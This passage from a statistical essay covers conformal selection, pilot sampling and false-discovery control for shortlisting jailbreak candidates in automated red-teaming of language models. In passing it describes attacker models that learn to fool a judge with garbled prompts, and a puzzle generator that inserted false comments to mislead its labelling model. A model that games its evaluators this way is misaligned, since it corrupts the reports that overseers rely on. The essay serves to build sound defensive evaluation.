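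DACS with null-reference e-values may move the cut up until no calibration nulls are above it. About 426 candidates remain, and the list can be as short as 20. A random choice of 20 would include one or two nulls, but DACS selects for variety. If the 24 high-scoring nulls look different from everything else and from each other, the most varied list could consist entirely of nulls.

The prompts that a judge mislabels may well look unusual. Samvelyan's explanation was that the prompts were unlike anything the evaluator had been trained on. Such prompts would probably also be far from ordinary attacks in an embedding. Since the Markowitz objective rewards outliers, it would rank garbled text that fools the judge above another working jailbreak.

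The effect reverses if the errors resemble each other. An attacker that finds one way to fool the judge may repeat it thousands of times. If the labelling model puts all of these outputs in one attack family, selecting more than one of them doesn't raise an objective that counts families. In the pool above, a list of 20 might then contain only one high-scoring null, and selecting for variety would have helped.

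The family labels can also be wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles and sorts them by the skills they require. In one experiment, the generator began adding comments claiming that simple scripts required complex skills. The labelling model repeated these claims, so the archive appeared to be full of varied puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code. A red team can't do quite the same, because it needs to read the prompt to identify the attack family, but it could at least remove any text in which the attacker describes its own strategy.

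One unexpected null also raises the FDP more in a short list than in a long one, by 10 percentage points in a list of ten but less than four in a list of 27. The shortest lists also rely on the cuts with the fewest calibration nulls above them, where the estimate depends most on the highest scores, which are the ones an optimising attacker is most likely to change.

A team could limit this risk by requiring DACS to keep at least, say, nine calibration nulls above the cut. This is still a valid stopping rule, and it caps a null-reference e-value at $(k+1)/10$. A shift of size $\varepsilon$ can then raise the average e-value by only a tenth as much as before. In the pool above, about 40 nulls would be above that cut and the minimum list would be 200, so the FDP would be around 20% at worst instead of 100%. Nobody appears to have tested this proposal. It also removes much of the benefit of DACS,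 since reviewers would have to read at least 200 candidates instead of 20.

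## An attacker that learns from earlier review rounds

The attacker in the previous section learned only from the judge. A red team that works in rounds can also pass its reviewers' labels to the attacker, so that it finds more real harm and repeats fewer false alarms. A constructed case has four steps:

1. In round one, the team shuffles the attacker's outputs and people label a random 99 of them.
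2. The team trains the attacker on those labels.
3. The retrained attacker generates a pool of 50 candidates for round two.
4. To save money, the team calibrates round two on the same 99 labels.

Step 2 makes the pool depend on the calibration set. If the 99 outputs had happened to be different ones, the attacker would have learned something different and written a different pool. If the team instead skipped step 2 and switched to another attacker it had built beforehand, the pool would come from a new distribution, but that distribution would not depend on which outputs people had labelled.

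Nair and colleagues' theorem covers neither case, because it requires exchangeable data. Choi lets the share of nulls differ between the calibration source and the pool, but assumes that the two samples are independent, which rules out feedback. The ACS method of Gui and colleagues also learns from labels as it goes, but it only re-ranks existing outputs.

### How feedback makes the comparison unfair

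Feedback can break the guarantee even if scores in the two rounds have the same distribution. Suppose the calibration set is a single null, and the judge is equally likely to give it any whole score from 1 to 10. The attacker learns this score and produces a null that scores one point higher, or 1 if the old null scored 10. The new null is also equally likely to have any score from 1 to 10, but it scores higher than the old one nine times out of ten, when a fair comparison would give it an even chance. If the DACS cut falls between the two scores, the new null's e-value is 2 when it scores higher and zero otherwise. Its average is 1.8, which is above the limit of 1.

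Real feedback could push the error in either direction. An attacker that avoids findings people rejected will produce fewer of the false alarms found in the calibration set. The old labels may then overstate the number of nulls, which makes the list safer than intended. But the attacker has no feedback on kinds of false alarm that nobody has labelled yet, so these can become common in the new pool while being absent from the calibration set.

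### Reweighting the old labels

If the pool comes from a different but fixed distribution, the team can sometimes correct for the change by counting some calibration outputs more than others. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each item a weight equal to the likelihood ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{probability of } x \text{ in the new distribution}}{\text{probability of } x \text{ in the old distribution}}.$$

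An output that is four times as common in round two as in round one gets a weight of four. One test of this weighting used 1,503 noise measurements from airfoils, with intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time. After a shift in the test data, the intervals contained it 82.2% of the time without weights and 90.8% with them.

Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, applied the same weights to selection. With clipped scores, the p-value of candidate $j$ becomes

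$$p_j = \frac{w_j + \text{total weight of the calibration nulls that outscore } j}{w_j + \text{total weight of all calibration outputs}},$$

where $w_j$ is the candidate's own weight. If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

In a constructed example, 80 of 100 calibration outputs use role-play and 20 use encoded text. In round two the proportions are reversed, so role-play outputs get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and encoded ones a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The total weight is still 100. Suppose four role-play nulls and three encoded nulls outscore an encoded candidate. Without weights, its p-value is 8/101, or 0.08. With weights, it is

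$$\frac{4 + 4 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 4}{4 + 100} = \frac{17}{104} \approx 0.16.$$

The unweighted version made the candidate look twice as promising as it should, because it relied mostly on role-play nulls.

Weighting also reduces the effective number of labels. Even if no null outscores the encoded candidate, its p-value is 4/104, about four times the unweighted minimum. In a pool of 50 at a level of 0.2, BH could then select it only in a list of at least 10, compared with at least 3 without weighting. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common formula for the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 100 labels here, it gives $100^2/325 \approx 31$.

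### What has to stay the same

Weighting requires that people be equally likely to label a given output as harmful in both rounds. The example with two attack families also assumes that role-play outputs in round two resemble those in round one. An attacker that has learned better role-play prompts breaks that assumption.

The team has to choose whether to compute weights from the judge's score alone or from the full text of each output. The likelihood ratio of scores is easy to estimate, but the share of outputs that are harmful at a given score can change between rounds. For example, 80% of outputs scoring above 0.9 might be harmful in round one and only 40% in round two, because the attacker has learned to produce harmless outputs that the judge scores highly. Reweighting by score can't detect this change. If the team uses the full text, the labelling rule is much more likely to stay the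 same, since a given text is equally harmful whichever attacker produced it, but the likelihood ratio is hard to estimate.

We can estimate the weight by training a classifier to tell the two rounds apart and using its odds. This worked well on the airfoil data, where logistic regression and a random forest both gave 91.0% coverage, but those data have only five input variables.

The two distributions must also overlap, which means that anything that can appear in round two must have had some chance of appearing in round one. If an attack family is entirely new, its likelihood ratio is infinite and its p-value is 1, so the method can never select it. Estimating the weights may hide this problem. In about 2% of cases, the random forest gave a probability of 1 that an item came from the shifted data, which implies an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues capped the probabilities at 0.99,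 which limits the weight to 99. For a red team, such a cap would allow the method to select candidates from a new family without any calibration outputs to compare them with.

Labels from round one's review list have the same problem. Jin and Candès give the example of a college that knows who graduated only among the applicants it admitted. A team can correct for this selection if it chose items at random with known probabilities. In one of Jin and Candès's tests, on the HIV data, compounds with higher predicted activity were more likely to enter the calibration set, and they computed the weights from those known probabilities. But DACS gives candidates below its cut no chance of being reviewed, so weighting can't make its review list represent the whole pool.

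### Why weighted p-values are not enough

BH on ordinary conformal p-values controls the FDR partly because the p-values tend to rise and fall together. If the calibration nulls happen to have low judge scores, every candidate tends to get a smaller p-value. With weights, a candidate's p-value can also be small because the calibration outputs have small weights, and this may coincide with *larger* p-values for other candidates. Jin and Candès prove that the positive dependence used in the usual FDR proof can fail for weighted p-values. BH with weighted p-values controlled the FDR in all their experiments, and they prove that it does in the limit of large calibration sets, but they have no proof for finite samples.

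Their solution, weighted conformalized selection (WCS), gives each candidate its own threshold, much as OptCS does, but uses weighted p-values and a single judge. Let $R_j$ be the number of candidates BH selects after we add candidate $j$ to the calibration set and set its p-value to zero. Candidate $j$ passes when its original p-value is at most $\alpha R_j/m$. A pruning step then finds the largest $r$ for which at least $r$ of the passing candidates have $R_j \le r$, and keeps those candidates. Two randomised versions of this step keep more candidates.

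WCS has an FDR of at most $\alpha$ in finite samples if the weights are correct and the calibration set and the pool are independent. If the estimated weights can be off by up to 20% in either direction, the bound rises to about $1.44\alpha$.

WCS also selects as many candidates as it can, without regard to variety. The proof for DACS doesn't carry over, because it requires each remaining null to be equally likely to come next in the ranking. But Jin and Candès show that the pruning step above is equivalent to e-BH, with an e-value of $m/(\alpha R_j)$ for each candidate that passes. This suggests that the team could prune for variety by computing these e-values at a strict level and then choosing any self-consistent set at a looser one, with both levels fixed in advance. Nobody appears to have tested this. Suppose 20 of 50 candidates pass at a level of 0.1, each with $R_j = 20$. Their e-values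 are 50/(0.1 × 20) = 25, so at a level of 0.2 the team can keep any 10.

### Weights for a pool that depends on the labels

None of these weighted methods covers step 2 of the constructed case. In the example with scores from 1 to 10, the new null has the same distribution as the old one, so every weight would be 1 and the unfair comparison would remain.

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of dependence *feedback covariate shift*. The labelled data come from one distribution, and a model trained on them determines a new distribution that new items come from. The labelling rule stays fixed. To weight a labelled item, the method swaps it with the new item in the training data, retrains the model, and uses the probability that the retrained model would produce the labelled item.

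In the example with one calibration null, suppose the old null scored 4 and the new one 5. If the old null had scored 5, the attacker would have produced a 6, so it could not have produced a 4. The correct weight for the old null is therefore zero, and the candidate's p-value is 1, which means this comparison provides no evidence.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested their method on protein design, using 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all with measured brightness. In each of 2,000 trials per setting, they trained a regression model on 96, 192 or 384 random variants and then drew a new variant with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda \times \text{predicted brightness})$. A larger $\lambda$ favors variants with high predicted brightness more strongly. For blue fluorescence, intervals with a 90% target contained the true brightness between about 90% and 92.4% of the time. But with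 96 or 192 training variants and $\lambda = 6$, many intervals were so wide that they covered the whole range of brightness in the data.

They also tried ordinary weights that ignore the feedback. These have no guarantee here, but often gave wider, more conservative intervals in the protein tests. The two kinds of weights were closer with more training data or a less aggressive search, because replacing one training item then changed the model less. So feedback through a few labels out of thousands may do less harm than the change in the distribution itself.

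In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to many rounds, where each new item can depend on everything before it. Computing the exact weights requires comparing the orders in which the data could have arrived. For 99 labelled outputs and three further steps, the calculation has on the order of a million terms (100 × 101 × 102), so they approximate it using only the most recent steps.

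In their protein tests with a neural network, weights based on the last three or four steps kept coverage at the target for all ten steps, while coverage with ordinary conformal prediction and the one-step method fell below it. Some of the intervals were infinitely wide. Prinster and colleagues avoided this without losing coverage by limiting how strongly the search could favour its top predictions. A red team could limit how much its attacker changes between rounds, but it would miss some of the attacker's new findings.

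### Keeping some labels from the attacker

A simpler remedy is to split the labels, using one part to train the model and a separate part for calibration. Fannjiang and colleagues point out that the calibration data and the new items are then independent once the trained model is fixed. The problem then becomes an ordinary change of distribution, which WCS can handle if the weights are right and the rounds overlap.

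A red team would have to hide more than the labels of the held-back outputs. If it used those outputs to calibrate round one, they affected the cutoff and therefore the list of selected candidates, so training the attacker on that list would leak information about them. The safest option is a labelled set that played no part in any earlier selection, judge training or attacker training. Keeping the held-back outputs secret only stops the new attacker from depending on them. They still need weights because they come from the old attacker.

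### Using the attacker's own probabilities

In the protein tests, the researchers knew the new distribution because they had chosen it. A red team may have something similar, since a language model assigns a probability to every text it writes. The probability of a candidate is the attacker's probability of writing the prompt, times the target's probability of giving that output. If the target hasn't changed, its part cancels and the weight is

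$$w = \frac{\text{new attacker's probability of the prompt}}{\text{old attacker's probability of the prompt}}.$$

These ratios quickly become extreme. If each of a prompt's 100 tokens is 5% more likely under the new attacker, the prompt's weight is $1.05^{100}$, or about 130. A few calibration outputs would then carry nearly all the weight, and the effective sample size could fall close to one.

For many attackers, the probability of writing a given prompt isn't available. OpenAI's GPT-Red revises its drafts after seeing the target's response, so the probability of the final prompt is a sum over every sequence of drafts that could have led to it. Exact weights that account for feedback would also require the attacker's probabilities after training on other versions of the calibration set. With 99 labels, that could mean about 100 training runs for each candidate. So the attacker's probabilities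 could plausibly supply weights only if the attacker writes each prompt in a single attempt, has changed little since round one, and never saw the calibration labels.

### From coverage to false discoveries

The results on feedback covariate shift concern coverage, the chance that a prediction set for one item contains its true label. They don't bound the FDR, and the HIV data have already shown that most of the selected items can be wrong even when coverage is good.

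The weights can provide a valid p-value for each candidate on its own, based on the levels at which the prediction set excludes the label "null". But all the candidates come from one attacker trained on the calibration set, and nobody appears to have shown that BH is valid under the resulting dependence between p-values. A standard correction for arbitrary dependence runs BH at $\alpha$ divided by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$. For a pool of 50, this sum is about 4.5, so a level of 0.2 becomes 0.044. With 99 equally weighted calibration outputs, the smallest possible nonempty selection would rise from 3 candidates to 12, and unequal weights would typically raise it further.

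### Selecting from a continuing stream

Some red teams may review candidates as they arrive. Running BH again after each arrival can reverse earlier decisions, even though a reviewer may have already read the candidates involved. At a level of 0.1, for example, a first candidate with a p-value of 0.1 passes on its own but fails once a second arrives with a p-value of 0.2.

*Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (Liu, Xi and colleagues) solves this with OCS-ARC, which assigns each arrival $j$ a share $\gamma_j$ of the error budget, with the shares adding up to at most 1. At each step it finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ of the p-values so far satisfy $p_j \le k\alpha\gamma_j$, and selects those candidates. Selected candidates stay selected, and ones that failed earlier can still pass later. The FDR is at most $\alpha$ at every step if the data are exchangeable.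 Liu and colleagues state that the guarantee fails under distribution shift, and their setting has no feedback. OCS-ARC therefore suits a stream from an attacker that doesn't change.

Other methods do use feedback. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) adds every newly labelled null to the calibration set. Its proof requires the nulls to be exchangeable given the real findings, so the attacker can get better at finding real harm as long as the distribution of its false alarms doesn't change. The method also requires people to label every arrival immediately, including those it rejects, which would defeat the purpose of a shortlist.

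They bound the *marginal* FDR, which is the expected number of nulls selected divided by the expected size of the list (counting an empty list as size one). The marginal FDR can be low even when many runs select only nulls. If half of all runs select a single null and the other half select 19 real findings, the marginal FDR is 0.5/10 = 5%, but the ordinary FDR is 50%. Lu and colleagues leave finite-sample control of the ordinary FDR as an open problem.

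*Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) proves its main guarantee without assuming exchangeability. The method chooses a set in each round and receives feedback only on the set's cost and whether it contained at least one success. Over many rounds, the share of successful rounds approaches a target $\phi$ for any sequence of inputs. The paper assumes identically distributed rounds only to show that the cost stays low.

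The method updates a running number $\lambda$ by $\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\phi - Y_t)$, where $Y_t$ is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. When $\lambda$ is high, the method tends to select larger, more expensive sets. It selects everything when $\lambda$ is above an upper limit and nothing when $\lambda$ is zero or below. This keeps $\lambda$ within a fixed range, so the sum of the differences $\phi - Y_t$ stays bounded and their average shrinks towards zero.

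For a red team, the guarantee would be that a target share of rounds produce at least one confirmed finding. A list with one real finding and 99 nulls counts as a success, so the guarantee does not bound the FDR. It also assumes that selecting the whole pool always succeeds, which is false if the pool contains no real harm.

The same kind of update could control false alarms over time. After each round, the team would change its level for the next by $\eta(0.2 - \mathrm{FDP}_t)$, and select nothing whenever the level is zero or below. An empty list has an FDP of zero, which raises the level, so the level cannot fall below $-\eta$. If the level starts at 0.1 and $\eta$ is 0.05, summing the updates bounds the average FDP over $T$ rounds by $0.2 + 3/T$, even against an attacker that sees every label. The bound is 30% after 30 rounds and 21% after 300. This is a proposal, and it does not limit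 the FDP in any single round.

### Would a test detect the change?

A team might reuse its old labels until a test shows that the data are no longer exchangeable. *Conformal test martingales* test this by betting against the assumption that p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The bettor's money starts at 1. If the data are exchangeable, it isn't expected to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

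In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) shows that such a test can miss a large change. He simulated 10,000 pairs of correlated numbers with averages of (0, 0), followed by 10,000 with different averages. When the averages moved to (2, 2), the bettor's money passed $10^{255}$, but when they moved to (20, 10), it didn't grow at all. The score behind the p-values measured only how well the second number fitted the first, and the larger change didn't affect that relationship.

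The missed change did no harm, because predictions of the second number from the first remained valid. A red team can't assume the same if its test uses judge scores from all outputs, since changes among nulls and real findings can cancel out. Suppose that out of 100 outputs in round one, the judge flags 45 of 50 harmful ones and 5 of 50 nulls. In round two it flags 36 of 40 harmful ones and 14 of 60 nulls. It flags 50 outputs both times, so a test that uses only the flags finds no change, but the FDP of the flagged set has risen from 10% to 28%.

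Hallberg Szabadváry also warns that an adversary who knows the score and the original distribution may be able to design a change that the test can't detect. He suggests combining several scores. This combination detected the change in his example but may miss others.

Testing only the nulls would reveal the change in the flagged set, because the share of nulls the judge flags rose from 10% to 23%. Small changes would still be easy to miss. In Choi's example, 1.5% of the pool's nulls outscore the whole calibration set, so a random sample of 100 nulls has a 22% chance of including none of these high-scoring nulls. A test on nulls also requires human labels from round two, and a team with a random sample of such labels could calibrate on them directly.

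## Labelling a random sample of the finished pool

Old labels cause trouble because they come from a different attacker, or because the attacker has learned from them. A red team can avoid both problems by waiting until the attacker has finished and then labelling a random part of the pool. Choi calls this part a *pilot sample*, and it replaces the old calibration set. The procedure has six steps:

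1. Stop the attacker and fix the list of candidates.
2. Fix the judge, the descriptions $Z$, the measure of variety, the FDR level and the pilot size $b$.
3. Draw $b$ candidates at random, so that every set of $b$ candidates is equally likely.
4. Have people label all of them, by the same rules that reviewers will apply to the final list.
5. Run CS or DACS on the remaining $m$ candidates, with the pilot as the calibration set.
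6. Have reviewers read the selected list.

Before the draw, the team can still delete duplicates, drop low-scoring candidates, or look at all the judge scores before deciding how many labels to collect. These steps are harmless because no candidate belongs to the pilot yet.

### Why a random draw is enough

Once the pool is frozen, each candidate's judge score and the label people would give it are fixed, so the only randomness left is in which candidates are drawn for the sample. *Design-based conformal prediction* (Wieczorek, 2023) connects conformal methods to survey statistics, where it is standard to reason from how the sample was drawn without modelling how the population arose.

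If we group any one null left in the pool with the nulls in the pilot, each null in the group was equally likely to be the one left behind, so the card argument applies. This holds even if the attacker optimised against the judge, learned from last month's reviews or copied itself a thousand times.

Duplicates do no harm either, because each copy is as likely to be drawn as any other candidate. Suppose 200 of 2,500 candidates are copies of one false alarm with the highest score in the pool. A pilot of 500 will contain about 40 of them. If ties count against the candidate, each remaining copy has a p-value of about 41/501, or 0.08. At a level of 0.10, CS could then select the copies only if it selected more than 1,600 candidates in total.

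Jin and Candès's theorem for draws without replacement assumes that no two scores are equal, but Choi's proof allows ties if they count against the candidate. For DACS, the random noise that breaks ties must be drawn separately for each copy.

Choi proves the FDR bound for a fixed library of molecules. In that design, the numbers of nulls in the pilot and in the pool are independent. A plain draw from one pool is slightly different, because a pilot with few nulls leaves more of them behind. Such a pilot also makes clipped CS less strict, so both effects push the FDR up. We can check that the bound survives. If the whole batch of $b+m$ candidates contains $M_0$ nulls and the pilot contains $B$ of them, Choi's argument for fixed labels gives

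$$\mathrm{FDR} \le \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\alpha(b+1)}{B+1}\cdot\frac{M_0-B}{m}\right] = \alpha(1-\pi) \le \alpha,$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that $b+1$ candidates drawn at random from the batch include no null. The middle step follows from averaging over all possible draws.

The bound for DACS also holds, because Nair and colleagues allow exchangeable data and random sampling makes whole items exchangeable, including their scores, descriptions and labels.

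The FDR now has a narrower meaning, the average FDP over all the pilots the team could have drawn from this particular pool, which is the pool the team cares about.

The pilot also helps with the high-scoring nulls that could fill an entire DACS list in the earlier example. Suppose the finished batch has 2,500 candidates, including 30 such nulls. A pilot of 500 will contain about six of them and leave 24 in the pool. At the cut just below them, DACS estimates $2000 \times 7/501 \approx 28$ nulls, so it must keep at least 280 candidates at a level of 0.10. Even if all 24 stay on the list, they make up less than 9% of it.

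### What breaks the guarantee

The pilot has to be a random sample of single outputs. If the team labels the 500 candidates with the highest scores instead, the nulls among them outscore everything left in the pool, and CS will usually select nothing. Labelling short or easy outputs first is more dangerous. The judge may also be more accurate on those outputs, in which case the nulls in the pilot score too low and the rest of the pool looks too promising. If the team deliberately samples some candidates more often than others, it needs the weights described earlier.

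Sampling whole attack sessions can also miss high-scoring nulls that cluster together. Suppose all 30 came from one session. If the team labels everything in a random fifth of the sessions, it has an 80% chance of missing all 30, compared with about 1 in 800 if it samples a fifth of the individual outputs. Wieczorek treats such cluster samples separately because they need different conformal methods. This is easy to overlook, and Wieczorek notes that several papers on conformal prediction used records from a US medical spending survey and appear to have ignored its complex sampling design.

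Reviewers may also skip outputs that are too long or unclear. Dropping these from the pilot makes it unrepresentative. Counting them as nulls is safer because it can only increase the p-values.

The team must not stop labelling when the labels look good, because this can push the FDR above the target level. In a constructed example, the pool's only candidate and all the pilot items are nulls, and the target level is 0.10. The team labels nine pilot items and selects the candidate if it outscores all of them, which happens 10% of the time. If it doesn't, the team labels ten more and selects the candidate if at most one of the 19 outscores it. This second attempt adds $1/20 \times 9/19$, or 2.4%, so the FDR is 12.4%, and each further round of labelling and testing would raise it again.

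Retuning the judge on the pilot makes the comparison unfair, as training it on any calibration set would. A team that wants a better judge can split the pilot at random, using one part for tuning and the other for calibration. It could also use ACS, the re-ranking method of Gui and colleagues, which can switch between kinds of model as it runs by testing each on the labels revealed so far. In simulations with three kinds of model, ACS with switching found more real candidates than CS did with any one of them, and the FDR stayed under control.

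Candidates that arrive after the draw had no chance of entering the pilot, so they should wait for the next round or get a pilot of their own. Deleting candidates after the draw can be just as bad as adding them. If the team labels the pilot and then removes from the pool everything that resembles a false alarm in the pilot, common kinds of false alarm disappear. The nulls that remain are mostly of rare kinds that the pilot happened to miss, so the pilot provides little information about them.

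Finally, the team has to choose its method before it sees any results. Choi warns that the guarantees for different ways of using a pilot don't cover running them all and keeping the longest list. If the team needs to choose the list's length later, it can use Zhu and Simeone's post-hoc method, which has a weaker guarantee.

### A test on molecules

Choi tested pilots on AqSolDB, a database of measured solubility, in the experiment that showed how much a biased source of nulls can raise the FDR. The judge, a random forest, was fairly good, ranking a random soluble molecule above a random insoluble one 90% of the time. Each of the 1,000 runs had 999 old labels, 20% of them nulls, and a pool of 2,000 candidates, 80% of them nulls. The pilot had 100 or 500 labels, and the target FDR was 10%.

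*Pooling* in the table means ranking candidates against the old nulls and the pilot nulls together. Each cell lists the FDR, then the power.

| Calibration nulls | Old nulls match the pool | Old nulls score too low | Old nulls score too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old nulls only | 4.0% / 8.0% | 20.6% / 40.5% | 0.03% / 0.06% |
| Pooled, 100 pilot labels | 7.8% / 15.6% | 17.7% / 35.2% | 1.9% / 3.8% |
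| Pooled, 500 pilot labels | 8.5% / 16.1% | 11.6% / 22.6% | 4.0% / 7.8% |
| Pilot only, 100 labels | 3.4% / 6.9% | 3.4% / 7.1% | 3.9% / 8.6% |
| Pilot only, 500 labels | 7.7% / 14.7% | 7.3% / 13.9% | 7.7% / 16.1% |

The pilot alone kept the FDR below 10% in every case. Its results hardly changed with the bias in the old nulls, since it doesn't use them. Pooling pushed the FDR above the target when the old nulls scored too low, and 500 new labels reduced the excess but didn't eliminate it.

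The pilot alone had low power. With only 100 labels, any non-empty list must contain at least 199 candidates. In the middle column, CS found about 28 of the roughly 400 soluble molecules on average, which implies that it returned a non-empty list in at most about 18% of runs. The FDR of 3.4% counts every empty list as zero, so the non-empty lists were about 20% null or more, on average. A team that gets a list from a small pilot therefore can't assume that 96% of it is real.

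Choi also simulated a better judge, keeping the same pool size and share of nulls but with real findings scoring three standard deviations above nulls. The pilot of 100 then had 69% power on its own, and the pilot of 500 had 83%.

*Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (Srivastava and Kassetty, 2026) reports a similar comparison for a different property of molecules, how readily they dissolve in fat. The 832 candidates all had core structures that appeared nowhere else in the data. At a target of 20%, the FDR was 30% when the calibration molecules shared core structures with the training data, and 16.5% when they were a random sample of 428 molecules from the same group as the candidates. These figures are rough because the experiment had only 18 repetitions.

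Their explanation is that the model was more accurate on molecules that resembled its training data, so too few calibration nulls got high scores. A judge trained on last year's attacks could cause the same problem for a red team if the calibration set also comes from last year.

### Adding the old labels to the pilot

Pooling old nulls with the pilot's is attractive because a small pilot has few nulls. In Choi's example, an archive contains 199 nulls and a pilot of 100 contains 80. For a pool of 2,000 at a level of 0.10, adding the old nulls reduces the smallest possible list from 199 candidates to 58. This reduction is useful if the old nulls score like the new ones. In the simulations with the better judge, pooling raised power from 69% to 82% with 100 pilot labels but made almost no difference with 500.

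But when the pool's nulls scored one standard deviation higher than the old nulls, combining the old nulls with a pilot of 100 gave an FDR of 27%, compared with 5% for the pilot alone. An attacker that optimises against the judge produces this kind of shift.

Choi derives a limit on the damage that holds for any old nulls, however misleading. With $K$ old nulls and $B$ pilot nulls, pooling can multiply the FDR bound by at most

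$$\frac{K+B+1}{B+1}.$$

In the example, this factor is 280/81, or about 3.5. The team could restore the original bound by dividing its level by 3.5, but Choi proves that the corrected method never selects a candidate that the pilot alone would have left out. A candidate that outscores all the nulls has a pooled p-value of 1/280 instead of 1/81, so its p-value and its threshold shrink by the same factor. If any old null outscores a candidate, that candidate is worse off than with the pilot alone.

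The old nulls help only if the team has good reason to believe they match the new ones, and a small pilot can't show that they do. I expect few red teams to have such a reason after a change of attacker, so using the pilot alone is the safer default.

### What the labels cost

For both CS and DACS, the smallest non-empty list has $m/(\alpha(b+1))$ items, rounded up. The table applies this to a pool of 2,000 at a level of 0.10. The last two columns give the number of real findings that people can expect to confirm by labelling the pilot alone.

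| Pilot labels | Smallest list | Pilot plus smallest list | Findings in the pilot if 20% are harmful | If 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 199 | 299 | 20 | 1 |
| 140 | 142 | 282 | 28 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 100 | 300 | 40 | 2 |
| 500 | 40 | 540 | 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 | 200 | 10 |

A small pilot needs fewer labels but leaves reviewers with a long list to read. Across the pilot and the list, they must read at least about $2\sqrt{m/\alpha} - 1$ outputs, which is 282 here. A team that can read only 200 outputs will therefore never get a list it can finish, whatever the size of its pilot.

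These are also best-case figures, which assume that no pilot null scores above the cut. With 500 labels, each pilot null above the cut adds about 40 candidates to the smallest list. With 100 labels, each adds about 198, so one high-scoring false alarm can leave the team with no list.

Larger pilots make the results more stable for the same reason. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) uses a related method to identify which AI answers to medical exam questions need no human check. Larger calibration sets made the error rate and the power vary less between runs, but going up to 1,000 labels brought little further improvement. A red team may need more labels than that if harm is rare in its pool.

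Filtering the pool first often reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose the team keeps the 500 candidates with the highest judge scores, draws a pilot of 100 from them and runs DACS on the other 400. The smallest list is then 40, the same as with 500 labels from the full pool. The pilot will also contain more real findings if the judge tends to score them higher. But the team learns nothing about harm among the candidates it dropped.

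### When simpler review is better

Reading candidates from the top of the judge's ranking usually confirms more findings per label than labelling a random pilot and then reading a selected list. Suppose 20% of a batch of 2,500 candidates are harmful and a team can read 540 outputs. A random pilot of 500 confirms about 100 findings, and a selected list of 40 with 10% nulls adds another 36. Reading the top 540 instead would confirm more than these 136 if just over a quarter of them were harmful. Almost any useful judge can reach that rate, since a random choice would already give 20%.

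The molecule data show the same pattern. In the study by Srivastava and Kassetty, about 22% of the candidates were hits, so the 428 random labels would have included roughly 93 hits. At a level of 0.2, CS then added about ten more on average. It selected nothing in a third of the runs at that level and in two thirds of them at a level of 0.1. Testing the 124 candidates with the highest predictions, without calibration, found about 76 hits.

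CS didn't choose better candidates either. At the 0.2 level, 66.1% of its selections were hits, against 65.7% for the same number of candidates taken from the top of the ranking. Srivastava and Kassetty describe its contribution as "a stopping rule" rather than an improvement to the ranking.

Top-score review is also the better choice when harm is rare. If 1% of the batch is harmful, reviewers would confirm about five findings in a pilot of 500, leaving 20 in the pool. Since the smallest list is 40, at least half of any list would be null. By Choi's inequality, the team would get an empty list at least four times out of five, even with a perfect judge. With top-score review, the same judge would rank all 25 harmful outputs first, and reviewers would find them within about an hour.

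Plain random review suits a team that wants to know what share of the pool is harmful. With 500 labels, the team can estimate a share of 20% to within about 3.5 percentage points. Random review also finds harmful outputs that the judge scores low, which top-score review would never reach, so it is the best of these plans for checking whether the judge misses some kinds of harm.

The pilot with CS or DACS is worth running when the selected candidates will create a lot of work before anyone checks them. Engineers might try to reproduce each attack on several models, or the team might send the list to another developer. A bound on the share of false alarms then saves work. If reviewers are going to read every selected output anyway, they will find the false alarms themselves, and the bound only limits how much time they spend on them.

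DACS can also use the pilot's findings. A team with 100 confirmed findings doesn't need another role-play attack if 60 of them are role-play. The team could change the coverage count to include only attack families with no confirmed finding in the pilot. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it is compatible with the stopping rule, because DACS puts the pilot's confirmed findings at the bottom of its list and the cut can pass them all before the search for variety starts. The new counting rule must not depend on the pilot's nulls, so the team should write it down before anyone sees the labels.
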